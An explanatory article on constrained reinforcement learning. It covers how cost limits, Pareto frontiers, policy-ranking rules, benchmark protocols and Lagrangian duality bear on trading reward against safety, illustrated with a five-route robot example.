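# Choosing between safety and reward in constrained reinforcement learning: comparing policies and setting the safety level

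## What is the trade-off between safety and reward?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many steps it shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Training is usually divided into episodes, each a fresh attempt, and the total reward from one episode is called the return. Because both the environment and the policy can be random, researchers judge a policy by its average return over many episodes.

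An agent can often earn more reward by doing more harm. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can earn more than careful driving, even after fines. Training can produce a reckless policy, a careful one, or something in between, so somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable for how much reward. Constrained reinforcement learning approaches that decision by scoring task performance and harm separately and setting a limit on the harm score.

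### Reward and cost as separate signals

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes a task in which a robot must drive into a green circle. Each time it arrives, the circle moves to a new place. The robot earns reward for moving closer to the circle and for reaching it. Other circles on the floor mark hazards. The robot can drive through a hazard without slowing down, but the environment records the entry in a second signal, the cost. By default, the cost is 1 on any step when the robot does something unsafe and 0 on every other step. When a hazard lies between the robot and its goal, driving straight through it brings the reward sooner but incurs a cost that a detour would avoid. An episode in these experiments lasts 1,000 steps, so its total cost can range from 0 to 1,000. A policy's expected cost is the average of that total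 over many episodes.

A designer could instead subtract a penalty for each unsafe step from the reward and keep a single score. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too severe. By limiting a separate cost, the designer can specify the desired outcome directly. Ray and colleagues also conjecture, though their experiments do not test it, that cost functions will transfer between tasks better than reward functions do, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

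They also report an objection to their own approach, that a designer can get a cost function wrong just as easily as a reward function, and the agent is then unsafe even though its cost looks acceptable. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with reward functions. This may make mistakes rarer, but a limit on cost still controls only the harm that the cost signal counts.

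Ray and colleagues trained several algorithms on 18 environments with hazards and other unsafe objects, and scored each one relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that received no information about cost in their set-up. A version of PPO that adjusts a penalty on cost during training reached 24% of plain PPO's return, with 24.5% of its cost per step over the whole of training. TRPO, a second standard algorithm, reached 33% of plain PPO's return and 26.5% of its cost rate when modified in the same way. These results show a real trade-off in these environments, but the averages probably overstate it because they include training failures. With a four-legged robot, the constrained version of PPO finished with a normalised return of 0.0, while the unconstrained version learned to walk well. Ray and colleagues attribute this to the constrained algorithms struggling to learn safe walking, so the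 result is weak evidence of how much reward a safe four-legged robot could get.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The mathematical setting starts from a Markov decision process, the usual model of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function r. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function c and a cost limit d. For a policy π and an episode of T steps, the expected return and expected cost are

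J_r(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

J_c(π) = E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T]

where E stands for the average over everything random in the episode. The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) over policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

A policy is feasible if its expected cost is at most d, so a lower d means a stricter safety level. Some problems have several cost functions, each with its own limit. Ray and colleagues combine all unsafe events into one cost, which is enough to show the trade-off.

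Many papers discount the cost total, so that an event t steps into the future counts only γᵗ times as much, for some discount factor γ below 1. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that the limit then has to be on the same scale as the total. For example, a limit of 25 over 1,000 undiscounted steps allows, on average, one unsafe step in 40. If γ is 0.99, an agent that keeps up that rate indefinitely has a discounted cost of only 2.5, so leaving the limit at 25 would allow one unsafe step in four.

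The constraint limits the average cost, so the CMDP treats a policy that incurs a cost of 20 in every episode the same as one that incurs 200 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the rest. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list seven common ways to write a safety constraint, some of which bound the chance of ever entering an unsafe state or apply at every step. They count the limit on expected total cost among the most popular, partly because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as the return, so methods for one carry over to the other. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both total reward and total cost under the environment's true dynamics, which the agent does not know. A designer who measures J_c from a finite number of episodes therefore has an estimate of it.

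Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually credit the formalism to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Routledge's description of the book presents a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, that minimises one cost while keeping the others under set bounds. One chapter covers flow control in a queue. Altman's 1994 paper *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* had already set out the discounted case for countably many states and actions. The book gave the subject a unified treatment and remains the standard reference.

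### Two objectives, one of them a limit

High return and low cost are two objectives, and the CMDP turns the second into a limit. In optimisation theory, this is the ε-constraint method, which *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) traces to Haimes and colleagues in 1971. The method optimises one objective and requires each of the others to stay within a bound. Solving the problem repeatedly with different bounds gives all the best available compromises.

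One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both return and cost and strictly better on at least one. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) uses the same definition for any number of objectives, though it studies the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The best available policies are those that no other policy dominates, and they form what is often called the Pareto frontier. A policy on the frontier can't be improved on return or cost without making it worse on the other.

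For return and cost, a single function describes the frontier:

R*(d) = the largest J_r(π) among policies with J_c(π) ≤ d.

R*(d) is the best return attainable at limit d. It never falls as d rises, because a looser limit keeps every feasible policy and may add new ones. If even the safest policy has an expected cost above d, no policy is feasible and R*(d) is undefined. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) describes solving a CMDP as selecting the point on the frontier that corresponds to the chosen limit. The slope of the curve at that point is the extra return per extra unit of allowed cost, which equals the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on cost that many training algorithms adjust) at the optimum.

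Constrained reinforcement learning puts a limit on the safety objective, whereas multi-objective reinforcement learning treats all objectives alike. Ray and colleagues justify the limit by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The limit marks that point. This is plausible for the load on a joint, where an engineer knows how much the part can bear. It is harder to accept for collisions with people. Even if 25 collisions are tolerable, 20 are better, but a CMDP is indifferent to differences in cost below its limit. With a limit of 25, it would accept the five extra collisions for any gain in return, however small.

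### Five routes across a floor

For example, suppose a robot can cross a floor with hazards by any of five routes, and we know each route's expected cost and expected return from many trial runs. Each route is a policy, and its expected cost and return together are its operating point.

| Route | Expected cost | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 12 |
| D | 50 | 15 |
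| E | 30 | 11 |

Route A avoids every hazard but earns little. Route D has the highest return and the highest cost. Route C dominates route E because it has a higher return (12 versus 11) and a lower cost (20 versus 30). Return and cost both rise at each step from A to B to C to D, and no route dominates any of these four, so they form the frontier.

With a limit in place, the robot takes the feasible route with the highest return.

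| Cost limit d | Feasible routes | Best route | R*(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | A | 2 |
| 10 | A, B | B | 5 |
| 25 | A, B, C | C | 12 |
| 50 | A, B, C, D, E | D | 15 |

Policy E is never the best choice, because policy C is feasible at every limit where E is feasible and has a higher return. E becomes feasible at a limit of 30.

If the robot must commit to one of the five routes, the frontier R*(d) is a step function. It stays at 2 until the limit reaches 10, at 5 until 20, at 12 until 50, and at 15 from there on. The robot takes C whether d is 20 or 49, but lowering d from 20 to 19 cuts the best return from 12 to 5. At d = 25, route C leaves 5 units of allowed cost unused, and no other single route within the limit gives a higher return. The general CMDP, as stated in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), allows all policies, including those that act at random, so a robot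 could use the spare allowance by sometimes taking C and sometimes D.

When several policies tie for the best return, the designer should take the one with the lowest cost. Suppose a sixth route had a cost of 24 and a return of 12. At d = 25 it would tie with C, and an algorithm that compares only returns might pick it, although C dominates it. *Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment* (2025), on the scheduling of power plants, cites the general result that if a problem with limits has exactly one solution, that solution lies on the frontier.

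### Preferring a policy, training one, setting the limit

The five-route example leaves out most of the practical difficulty because the numbers for each route are known. A designer with a real robot has to make three decisions, and making one well does not settle the others.

One question is which policy to prefer when the costs and returns of several are known. Dominance gives an uncontroversial answer, but it seldom applies. Five routes make ten pairs, and dominance decides only one of them, C against E. Whether C is better than D depends on how much cost someone will accept for 3 more units of return.

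A second decision is how to train for a given limit. Training with a limit of d = 10 does not necessarily produce a policy with an expected cost of 10. Spoor and colleagues trained a simulated robot on a goal-reaching task with that limit, using two common rules for adjusting the penalty on cost. Averaged over ten runs, one rule ended with a cost of 9.06 and a return of 6.62. The other ended with a higher return, 22.34, but its cost of 27.47 was far over the limit. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports that tightening the limit of a standard algorithm widened the violation in a simulated task called FormulaOne. Part of that increase could be arithmetic, since a cost that hardly changes exceeds a lower limit by more. Either way, changing d did not produce a usable frontier.

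The CMDP takes the limit d as given, so someone still has to choose it. Safety Gym's environments do not specify a limit either. Ray and colleagues leave it to the human designer, and they used 25 for every constrained run in their own experiments. Spoor and colleagues criticize researchers for often picking the number arbitrarily, without asking how restrictive it is for the task. In their own experiments, the effect of the limit depended on the task. On the goal-reaching task, the rule that had kept to the limit of 10 reached a return of 22.83 when they raised the limit to 25, though its cost of 25.52 was slightly over. Its return at the stricter limit was about 70% lower. On another task, in which the robot moves in a circle, the same rule returned 42.43 at a limit of 10 and 41.80 at a limit of 25. The best achievable return cannot fall as the limit loosens, but the runs at 25 had a standard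 deviation of about 10, so this small drop is well within the noise. The experiment therefore detected no loss of return from the stricter limit on that task.

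## When is one policy better than another?

A designer who knows the expected cost and return of every available policy still needs a rule for ranking them. Papers on safe reinforcement learning use dominance, a strict cut-off at the cost limit, a weighted sum of return and cost, and a lexicographic order that puts safety first. In the five-route example, all four rank route C above route E, but they give different results for many of the other pairs and sometimes lead to different choices of route for the robot.

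### Four rankings of the five routes

Comparing policies by dominance doesn't require deciding how much return a unit of cost is worth, but the only ranking it gives is C above E, whatever the cost limit is.

The feasibility-first rule ranks every policy within the limit above every policy over it. At d = 25, this puts A, B and C above D and E. Policies within the limit are ranked by return, highest first, which gives C, B, A. The CMDP doesn't define an order for policies over the limit, so a designer has to add one. Ranking them by how far they exceed the limit puts E, at 5 over, ahead of D, at 25 over.

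A weighted sum scores each policy as its return minus w times its cost, where w is a fixed weight. With w = 0.15, C scores 12 − 0.15 × 20 = 9, D scores 7.5, E 6.5, B 3.5 and A 2. D scores highest if w is below 0.1, C if it is between 0.1 and 0.5, and A if it is above 0.5. The limit of 25 doesn't affect these scores, but a designer can include the limit by penalizing only the cost above it. C then scores 12 at any weight, and D scores higher than C when w is below 0.12.

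Lexicographic order compares cost first and uses return only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same. No two routes here have the same cost, so return doesn't affect the ranking, and A ranks first with a return of 2.

| Rule | Ranking, best first | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | C above E, all other pairs unranked | Nothing |
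| Feasibility first, d = 25 | C, B, A, E, D | A limit |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.15 | C, D, E, B, A | A weight |
| Lexicographic, cost first | A, B, C, E, D | An order of priority |

Route D is second under the weighted sum and last under feasibility first.

### The Safety Gym protocol

The usual way of reporting results in this field comes from Safety Gym, a 2019 benchmark by Ray and colleagues. They record the average return J_r and average cost J_c per episode, and compare algorithms by these values at the end of training. They also record the cost rate ρ_c, the total cost over the training run divided by the number of steps.

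Their comparison rule puts feasibility first, so an agent that breaks the limit ranks below every agent that meets it. It then uses dominance to compare agents that meet the limit and have trained equally long, with cost rate in place of expected cost. Many pairs of agents therefore stay unranked, even when both meet the limit.

Returns and costs differ in scale from one environment to the next, so Ray and colleagues divide each by the result of unconstrained PPO in the same environment:

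normalised return = J_r / J_r(PPO)

normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(10⁻⁶, J_c(PPO) − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ_c / ρ_c(PPO)

For example, if PPO has a cost of 75 and the limit is 25, a policy with a cost of 30 has a normalised violation of 5/50, or 0.1. A policy with a cost of 20 scores 0 rather than a negative number, so a low cost in one environment can't offset a violation in another. The tiny constant prevents division by zero when PPO itself meets the limit. But in that case an excess of half a unit would give a violation of 500,000, so the measure only works in environments where an unconstrained agent is clearly unsafe.

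The averages over the 18 Safety Gym environments, with d = 25 and three training runs per environment, were as follows.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods are the versions of PPO and TRPO that adjust the penalty. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is a form of TRPO that calculates the penalty from scratch at every update. It achieved most of PPO's return but still had more than half of PPO's excess cost. CPO stayed over the limit in almost every environment, and Ray and colleagues think approximation errors were the cause. Their result contradicts the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, although Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers.

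Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other under the protocol, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return but PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate. If safety is measured by final violation instead of cost rate, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates. It also dominates on the subset of six environments that Ray and colleagues recommend for researchers with little computing power, with a return of 0.565 against 0.38 and a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323. However, a difference of 0.001 in cost rate is far too small to trust with three runs per environment.

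A weighted sum can reverse the protocol's ranking of CPO. If the score is normalised return minus w times normalised violation, CPO scores 0.784 − 0.593w and TRPO-Lagrangian scores 0.331 − 0.018w, so CPO scores higher when w is below about 0.79. At that weight, removing all of PPO's excess cost would add as much to the score as 79% of PPO's return. If w is below about 0.58, plain TRPO beats both, although it receives no information about cost. Under feasibility first, CPO ranks below both Lagrangian methods however high its return.

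### Just over the limit

The feasibility-first rule treats a cost of 25.1, just over the limit, like a cost of 250. A policy with either cost ranks below every policy within the limit, including one that stands still and earns nothing. Like the limit itself, this is easier to defend when the cost measures the load on a joint than when it measures collisions with people. Ranking the policies that exceed the limit by how far they exceed it separates 25.1 from 250, but a policy at 25.1 still ranks below one at 24.9, however much higher its return is.

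Noise makes the problem worse, because researchers compare a measured cost with the limit. If the limit is 25, a policy with a true expected cost of exactly 25 will fail about half of its evaluations. If its true cost is 24 and the standard error of the measurement is 1, it will fail about one time in six.

Costs this close to the limit are common, because a good algorithm uses most of the cost it is allowed. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compares 12 algorithms on nine tasks and prints in bold the best return among those that met a cost limit of 25. On the CarGoal task, the bold result went to the paper's own algorithm, also called CSPO, with a return of 27.11 and a cost of 24.0. PPO-Lagrangian had a slightly higher return, 27.70, but its cost of 26.8 disqualified it. The 95% interval around that cost was ± 2.0, so the true value may well have been under 25. On PointButton,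 another method was disqualified with a cost of 25.2 ± 0.5. With five training runs per method, we can't tell which side of the limit these algorithms are on.

Ray and colleagues allow for this by asking that the average violation be zero "or within noise of zero", but they don't say how large the noise is. They describe both Lagrangian methods as enforcing the limit more or less reliably, although the methods' average violations are slightly positive. They also say that other comparison rules will suit other situations. Any fixed tolerance would only move the cut-off, say from 25 to 26. It seems better to report the interval around each cost and leave two policies unranked when both intervals include the limit.

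### Costs during training

Cost rate is an average, so it doesn't show oscillation. With 1,000-step episodes, a training run that has a cost of 25 in every episode and one that alternates between 0 and 50 both have a cost rate of 0.025. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the unstable run is clearly worse. They defend the measure because a lower rate means fewer unsafe events, and because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths (although a very long run can dilute an early period of harm). They count all costs, not just those above the limit, arguing that equal total costs usually mean equal risk. The rate is also easy to compare with the limit, since a rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost per training episode was within the limit of 25.

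How much safety during training matters depends on where the training takes place. A collision in a simulator hurts nobody, so a designer choosing between two policies trained there can ignore what happened during training. Ray and colleagues included training costs because they expected more agents to learn directly in the real world. Their dominance rule considers both training cost and the final policy's performance, so a policy with a higher return and a lower final cost can fail to dominate another because its training cost was higher.

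Several later measures do register oscillation. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, averages the excess over the limit during training and divides it by the limit. With a limit of 25, a steady cost of 25 scores 0, while the run that alternates between 0 and 50 scores 0.5. Among four algorithms tested on the easiest version of each of eight tasks, P3O, which penalises cost above the limit, had the highest violation on all but one task. On a task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself, although its final policy was safe. However, the measure ignores cost below the limit, so a steady cost of 24 scores the same as no cost.

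OmniSafe's *Case Study*, from the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, instead measures the largest violation and how often the cost stays under the limit. It reports large swings for PPO-Lagrangian and much smaller extremes for a variant with a more responsive penalty. Its charts leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so they can omit the extremes it is studying. Belouadah and colleagues count how often training goes over the limit and how long it takes to get back under it, a first step towards measuring consecutive violations. They also record how much return the agent keeps after recovering, since it could get back under the limit quickly by giving up on the task.

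### Who chooses the weight?

A weighted sum avoids the jump at the limit, but someone has to justify the weight. Normalised scores make this harder because the same weight means different things in different environments. Suppose PPO has a return of 20 and a cost of 75 in one environment, with a limit of 25. With a weight of 1 on normalised violation, the penalty for each unit of excess cost is equivalent to 20/50, or 0.4, units of return. If PPO has the same return but a cost of 225 in a more dangerous environment with the same limit, the penalty falls to 20/200, or 0.1. The designer would then be penalising each unit of harm less in the environment where an unconstrained agent causes more harm.

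Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, try to avoid choosing a single weight. Their benchmark covers industrial planning problems, such as deciding when to switch power plants on and off. For each problem, they discard the dominated algorithms and rescale return and cost to run from 0 to 1. They then calculate

S = α × return − (1 − α) × cost

for 101 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. The algorithm that comes first over the largest share of these values counts as the best. TRPO-Lagrangian did so on three problems, more than any other algorithm, and it was undominated on seven.

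On the five routes, C wins by this method, with the highest score over 38% of the range, against 34% for A and 28% for D. But C's lead over A is narrow, and spacing α evenly is a choice about which preferences deserve attention. The rescaling also limits how much a very high cost can count. If D's cost were 500 instead of 50, D would still come first over about 19% of the range, because the highest cost always becomes 1. Ramanujam and colleagues warn that normalisation can shrink large violations and favour high-reward methods, so they also count how often each algorithm meets a limit of 25. TRPO-Lagrangian met it on five problems.

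They have one advantage over Safety Gym. An exact solver can find the best possible reward in their deterministic problems, so the baseline doesn't depend on how well somebody tuned PPO. They call a problem reasonably solved if an algorithm gets within 35% of the optimal reward with a cost below 25. At least one algorithm did this in five of the eight cases they discuss.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) replaces the weight with a ratio, the percentage fall in cost for each 1% fall in reward. A second version uses pessimistic estimates of both, so that erratic algorithms score worse. With route D as the reference, C cuts cost by 60% and return by 20%, for a ratio of 3, while A has a ratio of only about 1.2. The ratio can describe how efficiently an algorithm trades reward for safety, but it doesn't show whether the result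 is safe enough, because small changes can score very well. A policy that cut D's cost by 5%, to 47.5, and its return by 1% would have a ratio of 5 and beat C.

### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that train a policy to be as safe as possible first and to earn reward second. In one version, the agent keeps two estimates for every action, one of future safety and one of future reward. In each situation it discards any action whose safety estimate is more than a tolerance τ below the best, then takes the remaining action with the highest reward estimate. Another version adjusts the policy directly. It makes the policy as safe as it can, and raises expected total reward while keeping safety close to the level it has reached. It does both at the same time, but learns about safety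 faster.

The tolerance matters because two estimates are almost never exactly equal, so without it the reward would hardly ever affect the choice of action. Skalse and colleagues prove that the action-value version finds a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying all of them, and τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions. They concede that nobody can generally know this gap in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove that the loss of safety is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that allows a loss of 10 units, because small losses at each step add up.

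A tolerance on total cost is like a cost limit measured from the cost of the safest available policy. On the five routes, a tolerance of 25 selects C, as a limit of 25 does, because the safest route, A, has a cost of 0. If A were closed, the safest route would be B, with a cost of 10, so the tolerance would allow costs up to 35 while the limit stayed at 25.

Skalse and colleagues compared three lexicographic algorithms with three that use other kinds of constraint, running each ten times in three environments. The comparison is rough because the algorithms solved slightly different problems.

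- **CartSafe:** The agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. The lexicographic algorithms and two of the three others learned fairly safe policies. One lexicographic algorithm, LDQN, had the highest reward of these and roughly matched unconstrained methods. The other two reduced cost further and earned less.
- **GridNav:** The agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares, and random slips sometimes push it off course. LDQN was the safest algorithm but earned no reward at all. The other two lexicographic algorithms earned the most, at about the same level of safety as two of their rivals.
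- **Intersection:** The agent drives a car through dense traffic. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but they still learned to reach the destination more often.

The main risk of the lexicographic order, as the GridNav result for LDQN shows, is that it will give up any amount of return for a small gain in safety. Skalse and colleagues describe the Intersection result as failing gracefully, because the algorithm makes progress on the second objective when the first is too hard. That may be reasonable in a game, but a car that crashes as often as one driven at random should probably not be driven at all. A limit on collisions would at least have marked all these policies as unacceptable.

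The strongest argument for the lexicographic approach is that it doesn't require knowing in advance how much safety is possible. If a designer sets d = 5 when the safest policy has a cost of 10, the constrained problem has no solution, but the lexicographic order still selects the policy with a cost of 10. It could be useful for finding the lowest attainable cost before setting a limit.

### Rankings in recent benchmarks

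Several recent papers still compare algorithms by feasibility first in their main results, usually alongside other measures. Tomilin and colleagues give a "win" to the algorithm with the highest reward among those with a cost below 25, and separately report how often each algorithm is safe. They tested the algorithms on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with ten training runs each.

| Algorithm | Wins out of 24 | Safe |
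|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO, unconstrained | 2 | 12% |

FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy, and CRPO switches between raising reward and reducing cost. P3O wins most often, but PPO-Lagrangian is safe most often, so neither is better on both scores. Counting wins also treats a narrow win the same as a large one. An agent may also be safe because the task is easy. At the easiest level, even unconstrained PPO met the limit on two of the eight tasks.

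*SB-TRPO* (2025) combines dominance with minimum standards. Its results table greys out every dominated method. It marks the highest reward only among methods with a safety probability of at least 50%, and the highest safety probability only among methods with a positive reward. The reward condition stops a method from winning on safety by doing nothing useful. The choice of limit can also determine whether methods can be ranked. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a uniform limit of 20 pushed every method's return close to zero on two tasks.

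All of these rankings rest on a small number of training runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm 20 times on the easiest tasks to see how many runs a reliable comparison needs. The 95% interval was about ±40% of the mean score with three runs and about ±22% with five. These figures are for single tasks, so an average over 18 environments should vary less, but small differences in Safety Gym's results may still be due to chance. On two tasks, the interval was narrower after three runs than after 20 because the first three happened to have similar scores.

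More runs don't make a comparison fair if one algorithm is better tuned than another. On a task in which a robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues reduced a setting that controls how far PPO can change its policy in one update. The setting is part of ordinary PPO and has nothing to do with safety, but reducing it raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and a third algorithm from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS.

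## Is a safety limit the same as a price on harm?

A fixed weight on cost acts as a price. An agent trained with a weight of 0.2 gains by taking on one more unit of expected cost whenever that brings more than 0.2 units of return. A cost limit instead sets a maximum amount of harm. Under mild assumptions, every limit has a matching price, and a designer who knew that price could calculate the best return the limit allows. But training at the matching price may still produce a policy that breaks the limit, and limits and prices lead to different behaviour when the task changes.

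### From a limit to a price

The link between the two is the Lagrangian, which for a CMDP with one limit is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), where λ ≥ 0.

L subtracts λ from the return for each unit of expected cost above d and adds λ for each unit below it. The formula describes a game in which the designer picks a policy, and an opponent sees it and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over the limit, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. The designer therefore does best by picking the feasible policy with the highest return, and that return is R*(d).

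If the opponent instead has to fix λ first, the designer's best reply is the policy that maximises J_r(π) − λJ_c(π), because the term λd is the same for every policy. This is a weighted sum with w = λ, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can search for this policy by using r − λc as the reward at each step. The score of the best reply, g(λ), is never below R*(d), because at any λ the best feasible policy scores at least its own return. The dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest g(λ). If that lowest value is above R*(d), the difference is the duality gap.

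For the five routes with a limit of 10, the scores are as follows.

| Route | L at d = 10 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 10λ | 2.5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 12 − 10λ | 11.5 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| D | 15 − 40λ | 13 | 3 | −5 | −17 |
| E | 11 − 20λ | 10 | 5 | 1 | −5 |
| g(λ) | | 13 | 9 | 7 | 10 |

As with the weighted sum earlier, the winner changes from D to C at λ = 0.1 and from C to A at λ = 0.5. The lowest value of g is 7, at λ = 0.5. But the best single route within the limit is B, with a return of 5, so the duality gap is 2.

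No price λ makes B score highest, because B beats A only if λ is below 0.3 and beats C only if λ is above 0.7. Yet no single route dominates B, and it is the best route for any limit from 10 up to 20. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a well-known weakness of weighted sums, which can't reach policies in a concave part of the frontier.

### Mixtures fill the dent

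If the robot tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode and takes A on heads and C on tails, its expected cost is 10 and its expected return is 7. This mixture has the same cost as B and a higher return, and it closes the duality gap. At d = 25, the robot can take C in five episodes out of six and D in the sixth, for an average cost of exactly 25 and return of 12.5, compared with a return of 12 from C alone.

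With mixtures, the frontier is no longer a step function. It consists of straight lines from A to C and from C to D, and is flat after that:

- R*(d) = 2 + 0.5d for limits from 0 to 20
- R*(d) = 12 + 0.1(d − 20) for limits from 20 to 50
- R*(d) = 15 for limits above 50

This frontier is concave, which means that each extra unit of allowed cost adds no more return than the one before. Any frontier is concave if choosing between policies at random is allowed. For example, if a fair coin decides between the best policies for limits of 10 and 30, the expected cost is at most 20 and the expected return is halfway between theirs. The best return at a limit of 20 is therefore at least that high.

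Concavity also explains why the multiplier equals the slope. At a price of λ per unit of cost, taking on more cost is worthwhile until the frontier's slope falls to λ. The price λ* that matches a limit d is therefore the slope at d. Here it is 0.5 for limits between 0 and 20 and 0.1 for limits between 20 and 50. At a limit of exactly 20, where the two lines meet, any price from 0.1 to 0.5 matches.

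### The linear program

A real policy makes many choices in an episode, but the same geometry applies. The argument uses the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. With discounting, it is

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the numbers add up to 1. Return and cost are then simple sums:

J_r(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

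J_c(π) = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Both are linear in x, although neither is linear in the policy's action probabilities. Not every table of numbers is a possible x, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. For starting probabilities μ and transition probabilities P, each state s has to satisfy

Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′).

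These equations are linear too, and so is the limit on cost. The CMDP is therefore a linear program, which means it maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows how to recover a policy from the solution. In each state, the policy takes each action with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in that state. Such a policy uses only the current state, yet it can match the average return and cost of any procedure, including one that tosses a coin to choose between two policies. Averaging two occupancy measures gives another valid one, so the frontier is concave.

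Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, trace the linear programming solution to Kallenberg (1983) and the Lagrangian one to two papers from 1985. The linear program needs known transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair, so it's only practical for small problems.

In a small example from Szepesvári's post, the best policy has to randomise. In the simplest version, each episode lasts one step and starts in a left or a right state. On the right, the agent collects 1 unit of reward and 1 unit of safety credit. On the left, it can stay and get nothing, or move and gain 1 unit of reward while losing 1 unit of credit. Average credit must not fall below zero. If 75% of episodes start on the left, the credit from the other 25% lets the agent move with probability 1/3 when it starts on the left. Its average reward is then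 0.5, twice what it would get by always staying. Always moving would break the limit.

If only 60% of episodes start on the left, the agent can move in two out of three left-hand starts. With a fixed price on harm, the best action in a state depends only on what can happen afterwards, but with a limit on average harm, it can also depend on how often episodes start elsewhere. Under such a limit, making one part of a building safer can therefore lead the agent to take more risks in another.

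### The zero-duality-gap theorem

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for discounted CMDPs, even when states and actions are continuous. The proof mainly assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). Among the five routes, A meets this condition for any limit above 0. Policies must also be free to use any probability distribution over actions, because the proof combines two policies into a third whose occupancy measure is the average of theirs.

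The theorem guarantees that the lowest g(λ) equals the best return, but not that training at λ* will find the right policy. At d = 10 and λ* = 0.5, A and C have the same score in the table above, as does every mixture of the two. A training algorithm that maximises L with this λ could produce A, whose return is only 2, or C, which has twice the allowed cost. Spoor and colleagues describe training with a fixed λ* as equivalent to solving the constrained problem, but this is only true if a single policy has the highest score.

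Ties like this are probably common, because a problem with a limit often has only randomised best policies. A problem without limits always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, so in those cases several policies must tie at λ*. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no choice of prices, or weights, singles out the best policy. An agent moves among three places and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them, and as much time as possible in the third. The best policy picks each available move with equal probability. If the weights on the two required places are both below 1, the agent spends half its time in the third place and too little in at least one of the others. If either weight is above 1, it stays in the place with the larger weight forever. If both are exactly 1, every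 policy gets the same score.

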